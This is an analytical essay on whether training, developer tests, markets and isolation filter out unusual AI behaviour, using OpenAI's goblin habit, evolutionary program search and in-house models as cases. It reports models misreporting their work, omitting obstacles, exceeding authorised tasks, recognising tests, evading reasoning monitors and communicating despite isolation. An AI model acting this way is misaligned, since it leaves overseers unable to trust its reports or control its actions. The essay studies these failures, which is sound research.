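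OpenAI rewarded playfulness without meaning to reward mentions of goblins, which came with it as a correlated trait. The habit then spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which some rewarded answers contain the habit, the model produces more such answers, and later training uses them as examples. The habit could therefore pass to the next model through data, even if the developer trained that model from scratch.

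OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples in its fine-tuning data. The company resorted to a written instruction for Codex, its programming tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction as forbidding mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

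Several filters acted on the goblin habit, in opposite directions. The reward signal favoured it, and ordinary evaluations missed it because no score dropped sharply. People noticed it, and OpenAI then acted against it, but about four months passed between the first measurement and the removal of the Nerdy personality, and a later model still had the habit. OpenAI reports no loss of customers over the goblins, so there is no sign that competition did any of this. OpenAI also published a command that removes the Codex instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

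This habit was unusually easy to trace because anyone can search a million answers for the word "goblin". If an assistant tends to leave out bad news, there is no such word to search for, so somebody has to know what the answer should have contained.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also reject a model before customers see it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar"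 on these points.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports Jain's comment that the same model showed progress on "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. A model that persists through obstacles may also exceed its permissions. If the two traits are correlated, selecting for persistence alone would also increase overreach, but OpenAI tested for overreach too. A buyer who measured only the share of tasks completed might have preferred the rejected model.

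OpenAI had competitive reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled the model, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The cancellation is therefore evidence against the view that competition always forces a company to sell a model it has doubts about. But OpenAI was also under outside pressure over safety. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. OpenAI cited only the test results, and outsiders can't tell how much each influence mattered.

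OpenAI canceled the release but kept the underlying model for further training, so only one variant disappeared and development of its line continued. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as meant for complex professional projects. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety, on the same day, 17 November.

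The main findings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, are that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting had been one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse in this respect than the rejected one. A related fault reached customers, perhaps because further training had reduced it to a level that OpenAI considers acceptable, or perhaps because the company accepted more of it in exchange for other improvements.

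GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi concludes that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because a steady score could then hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model acts differently, but these results make any filter that relies on such tests less trustworthy, including the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

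Customers can now choose for themselves, but they will probably select for price and style long before they select for honest reporting. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens", and the company told Bloomberg that the model's documents "read less like AI". Buyers can check both claims within a day. If a model leaves an obstacle out of its report, they may find out only when the project fails, and perhaps not even then.

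### From single cases to rates

One good case can refute a claim about what filters always or never do, but it doesn't show how likely the next unusual model is to survive.

Published cases can badly distort those odds, because an oddity found after release makes a better story than a checkpoint deleted before it. Suppose developers notice 110 oddities in a year, 100 before release and 10 afterwards. If one in a hundred of the early discoveries becomes public, and half of the late ones do, outsiders hear of six cases. Five of those six got past the developers' tests, so the tests seem to fail 83 per cent of the time, although they missed only 9 per cent of the oddities that anyone noticed. Oddities that nobody ever notices count in neither figure, which can make the tests look better than they are.

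Most of these cases also involve OpenAI, partly because it publishes accounts of its own mistakes. A company that published no such accounts would look free of oddities, and its customers couldn't tell whether it had removed them or overlooked them.

Estimating a rate requires a list of cases that somebody drew up before knowing the outcomes. If auditors followed 60 randomly chosen releases, had a reliable test for some serious fault and found none, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one release in twenty had it. Sixty cases from the news would not support that conclusion, however detailed. For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues propose that the organisers permanently publish the score of every variant a developer submits, including the private ones. Outsiders could then compare the 26 variants a developer dropped with the one it released.

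## Isolated systems

Even a complete record of leaderboard scores would omit AI systems that are never ranked. A company may use a model only for its own research, a government may keep one secret, and a firm that controls its market may sell an unusual product that no competitor can replace. Only some filters apply to each of these systems.

### Four kinds of isolation

A system has no rivals when nobody else can offer a substitute. If an airport allows only one company's check-in agent, that company has a small monopoly. The extreme case is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *What is a singleton?* (2006) as a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. Passengers who dislike the check-in agent can fly from another airport, but nobody could leave a singleton's territory. In both cases, whoever owns the system can still test and replace it.

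A model that a laboratory uses only in-house, or that a state builds for its own secret use, has no customers. But the staff who work with it can complain about its manner, and they will avoid it if it annoys them and they have another. It also has to compete with other projects for computing time. An army's system faces an enemy as well, but only in wartime, so a planning system with a hidden flaw could stay in use through twenty years of peace and fail only once fighting starts.

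Some AI systems are protected from outside rivals, such as an insurer's private fine-tune of an open model or an assistant sold in a country that bars foreign ones. They may still face competition inside their niche. Twenty domestic firms may compete hard behind a closed border, and customers will leave the bad products, but switching won't help them avoid a peculiarity that all twenty products share.

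An organisation has slack when its resources exceed its needs by so much that waste has no serious consequences. Suppose an unusual in-house agent costs £5 million a year more to run than an ordinary one. A company that would otherwise make a profit of £3 million now makes a loss and has to find out why, but a company with a profit of £500 million may never investigate the extra cost.

| Kind of isolation | What the system escapes | What can still remove it |
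|---|---|---|
| No rivals | Replacement by a better or cheaper product | The owner's tests, and users who can do without it |
| No customers | Reviews, cancellations and lost sales | The developer's tests and the staff who use it |
| Protected niche | Rivals and customers outside the niche | The developer's tests and competition inside the niche |
| Slack | Bankruptcy and pressure to cut costs | The developer's tests and complaints about anything except cost |

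Training comes first and shapes an isolated model as much as any other. The system also has to be competent enough to act. A model that can't write working code won't do a laboratory's programming, however rich and secretive the laboratory is, although its file may stay on a disk for years. This competence requirement filters out few goals. It also doesn't remove an agent with circular preferences, since perhaps nobody in a closed laboratory will exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts but that leaves it worse off.

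### Lessons from islands

On islands without ground predators, many kinds of birds have lost the ability to fly. Biologists call this relaxed selection, because flying badly no longer gets a bird killed. Some selection continues, though, because flight muscles take energy to grow and maintain, and a bird that never has to escape may do better with smaller ones.

Something similar could happen to a model that a laboratory uses only to prove theorems. Customers no longer punish rudeness, so whether the model stays polite may depend on how politeness affects the proofs. If long courteous explanations take time away from the mathematics, further training will tend to shorten them. The model could end up behaving in ways the public would find very odd, although nobody intended that.

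Islands can also differ because of who arrived first, or who survived. In about 1775, a typhoon left roughly twenty people alive on Pingelap, an atoll in Micronesia. One of them evidently carried a gene for complete colour blindness. The condition is extremely rare elsewhere, but between 4 and 10 per cent of the islanders now have it. The gene became common because the population descends from so few people, not because it helped anyone survive. Biologists call this a founder effect.

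Organisations that build all their internal tools on one base model risk the same thing. Suppose that 2 per cent of the available base models have some hidden alien goal, and that fifty organisations each choose a base model at random. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one organisation has that goal in all its tools. The expected share of tools with the goal across all fifty organisations is still 2 per cent, but an affected organisation has no ordinary system to compare its tools with.

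Contact with the outside works against such differences. Population geneticists describe this with a model of an island that receives migrants from a continent. Suppose that a company uses many agent set-ups, and that an unusual one suits its work, so that staff copy it 1 + s times for every copy of an ordinary one. In each round, staff also replace a random fraction m of all set-ups with ordinary ones from a public collection. If the unusual set-up has a share p, its share in the next round is

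p′ = (1 − m)(1 + s)p / (1 + sp),

and in the long run it settles at

p* = 1 − m(1 + s)/s,

or disappears if this is zero or less. With a local advantage of 10 per cent (s = 0.1), the unusual set-up keeps 78 per cent of the company's work if staff import 2 per cent of set-ups per round, and 45 per cent if they import 5 per cent. It disappears once they import just over 9 per cent.

A set-up that is harmless but gives no advantage needs much stricter isolation to survive. If s is zero and staff import 2 per cent per round, its share halves about every 34 rounds. That takes about five weeks if each round is a day of copying prompts, but 17 years if each round is a new generation of base models and two generations arrive each year. The same rate of import can therefore make a company's prompts ordinary within a few months while its base models stay unusual for decades.

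### Singletons and slack

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) presents isolation from competition as a possible safeguard. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can be copied. Some spend part of their time on art, play and friendship, while others do only profitable work and can use the extra time to multiply. In another scenario, people gradually hand over their mental functions to specialised programs until no conscious person is left. Competition would produce either outcome gradually, without anyone having to choose it.

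Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, competition would remove the unusual goals that people value, which is the opposite of what people usually hope it will do. Under those conditions, he argues, only worldwide control over which minds multiply could prevent this, and that would take a singleton.

A singleton could also protect terrible goals. Bostrom accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and argues only for a good one, which could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not. A singleton's goals would depend on the government, alliance or machine that established it (a founder effect), and no rival would be left to correct them.

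To remain a singleton, the ruling body would still have to put down threats and keep control of its territory, and some mistakes could make it lose its position. It could have very strange goals, but it couldn't be badly wrong for long about which of its officials were plotting against it. It could also allow plenty of competition below the top, for example among firms that sell AI systems, and that competition would work much as it does now.

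Slack protects beliefs as well as goals. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people today hold an exceptional number of false beliefs, and of values that don't help them leave descendants. One of his reasons is that wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes, so "we can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs". Our hunting ancestors had plenty of misconceptions, but harmful ones were rarer because people living near subsistence had little to fall back on when they were wrong.

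Hanson expects the slack to run out. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms to produce it with. Meanwhile, groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, would grow faster than the economy and bring income per person back towards subsistence. Mistakes would then have serious consequences again. He makes an exception for a world with strong central controls, which could limit population growth. One reader objected that such controls are likely, because those in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes trouble.

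Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, Hanson wrote that he had noticed the fall in cultural variety and selection pressure but had not thought enough about how hard and painful it might be to raise the pressure again. People who benefit from slack have reasons to defend it. His forecast also concerns the very distant future, but an odd AI system may need only a few years of slack to become part of how a company works.

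### Isolation by design in evolutionary search

For decades, engineers who evolve programs have deliberately isolated variants, because unrestricted competition tends to discard promising ones too early. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves both the structure of small neural networks and the strength of their connections. A new structure usually does badly at first because its connections haven't been tuned yet. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and divides each network's score by the size of its species.

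Suppose twenty ordinary networks score 80 each and one with an unusual structure scores 30. After each score is divided by the number of networks in its species, the ordinary species has a total of 80 and the unusual one still has 30, so the unusual network gets 27 per cent of the next generation's offspring. Without species it would get less than 2 per cent. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT with and without species on balancing two poles on a moving cart. The version without species failed in a quarter of its runs and needed about seven times as many evaluations as the version with them.

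MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps a separate place for each kind of variant. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses it to evolve programs that retrieve documents. It arranges programs in a grid by code length and by how much they differ from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the new program scores higher than the one already there. A strange program that scores 60 can therefore stay in an otherwise empty cell, while an ordinary one that scores 90 is rejected because its cell already holds a program that scores 91. *GAE* (2026) notes that, under this rule, the total score of all the cells can never fall.

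AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, has language models rewrite programs and keeps the results in a database. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites and separate "islands" as inspirations for the database but don't explain how it works, whereas open-source systems modelled on AlphaEvolve do explain theirs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says the islands are meant to prevent premature convergence, in which the whole population settles on one approach before the search explores others.

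In *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), every island begins with several independent attempts at the same problem. In each round, the system picks a program on each island for a language model to improve. It usually favours high-ranking programs, with the best twice as likely to be picked as the second best, but it picks at random at least a fifth of the time. It then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the same island.

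At fixed intervals, the system copies some of each island's top programs to neighbouring islands. It never copies an island's best program, and it copies any other program at most once. In a ring of ten islands, where each has two neighbours, an idea needs at least five migrations to reach the opposite side. If every island exchanges programs with every other, an idea can reach any island in one migration.

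Assumpção and colleagues compared these arrangements on the problem of fitting 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Only the ring beat the score that AlphaEvolve's developers had reported. Islands that all exchanged programs with one another did only slightly better on average than islands with no exchange. Good ideas could not spread between completely isolated islands, and too much contact reduced variety.

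In a second comparison, Assumpção and colleagues tested protected niches by replacing the MAP-Elites archive with a single pool, in which a new program only had to beat the worst existing one. With this change, the search no longer exceeded AlphaEvolve's score.

Both comparisons come from one problem, with three runs of each arrangement, and the differences are tiny. The best result was 2.93956, about 0.06 per cent above AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. In a closer analysis of three runs of the full system, two beat AlphaEvolve and one fell short by 0.16 per cent. An arrangement with an even chance of success in each run would fail all three one time in eight. The results fit the theory of migration and selection but are weak evidence for it. Researchers also disagree about how much evolution adds to such searches, as the title of *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) suggests.

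The Darwin Gödel Machine protects weak variants by keeping nearly all of them. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, but the language model inside them stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one agent and added new ones to an archive over 80 rounds. To enter the archive, an agent must have code that runs and still be able to edit code. Agents that score well and have few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

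The best agent solved 50 per cent of the test problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 per cent for the first. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both and so would never have produced the best agent. However, Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on 60 problems or fewer. A score of 40 per cent on 60 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so a small drop may be due to chance.

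Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, and it did worse on both of their benchmarks. But this version always continued from its latest working agent, even if an earlier one had scored higher. The comparison therefore shows that being able to return to old versions helps, but it doesn't test the archive against a strict contest in which only the best agent survives.

Drift can be strong on small islands. By default, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps at most 25 algorithms on five islands, so the approach developed on an island can depend on luck.

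All these systems isolate variants from rivals but give them the same test, so a program that exploits flaws in the scoring can take over every island separately. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second agent to look for such programs and rejects them before they enter the database. The experiments involve unusual architectures and problem-solving methods. None of them tests whether isolation preserves unusual goals, although nothing in the mechanism would prevent it from doing so.

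### Models that stay in the laboratory

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, includes many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without such a formal proof could contain errors.

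The model had no customers, but its work still faced outside judgement. Lean rejects invalid steps, and mathematicians can look for mistakes in the parts Lean doesn't check. These checks filter strictly for correct mathematics but do very little to filter anything else, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author is polite, deceptive or indifferent to people. OpenAI can also choose which results to publish, so to estimate the model's reliability, outsiders would need to know how many problems it attempted as well as how many manuscripts OpenAI published.

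OpenAI still had rivals in mathematics, and a competitor with better results could have embarrassed it into changing the model. That pressure acts through the developer's reputation and concerns only the published results. The manuscripts don't show whether the model had an unusual architecture or unusual goals, so the case illustrates how a system can avoid pressure from customers, but it isn't evidence that an unusual system has survived that way.

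Other in-house use can be extensive. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so a shared blind spot could affect both the work and its assessment. If the models help prepare training data, they can also pass on habits to their successors without any customer choosing them, as OpenAI's models did with their fondness for goblins.

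Developers sometimes restrict a model before it has customers. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. This was in August, almost four weeks before the first customers received the model. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer's own filter worked without the market, though it only restricted the model's use and did not delete it.

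Staff are likely to miss rare behaviour that the public would soon encounter. Suppose 2,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with an internal model. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will come up about once every 25 days, and whoever sees it may dismiss it. In a public product with 100 million conversations a day, the same fault would come up about 100 times a day. Employees also tend to use the model for a narrower range of tasks than the public would, so some faults might never appear.

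### How long isolation lasts

Isolation alone can't make an ordinary model unusual. The unusual trait has to come from an unusual founder, training for an unusual purpose, or chance. This is a strong objection to expecting unusual goals in isolated systems, because if training rarely produces such goals, laboratories will rarely have any to protect. Isolation is still relevant, because competition can filter out unusual designs only if they arise in the first place, and isolation could then protect them.

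Isolation also tends to break down. Employees change jobs and bring their methods with them, governments open markets, and monopolies lose their advantage when technology changes. A laboratory that trains a private model on other companies' output gives that model ordinary habits. Separation can fail even in a test designed to ensure it. METR found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another during an evaluation in July 2026.

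However, leaks are slow to change anything that people rarely copy. Leaks can make an isolated population more ordinary, but some also spread its unusual designs to the outside world. If an employee publishes an unusual set-up from the company where it evolved, outsiders may copy it for the trait that made it useful there and get its other traits as well.

When a developer releases a model after years in the laboratory, customers can reject it for rudeness, high prices or frequent mistakes, as they would any other model. But they may miss a hidden goal that the developer's tests also missed, and they can act only on the models the developer releases. If the laboratory has already trained a successor on the first model's output, customers can reject the first model while the laboratory uses a successor with the same flaw in its next round of research.
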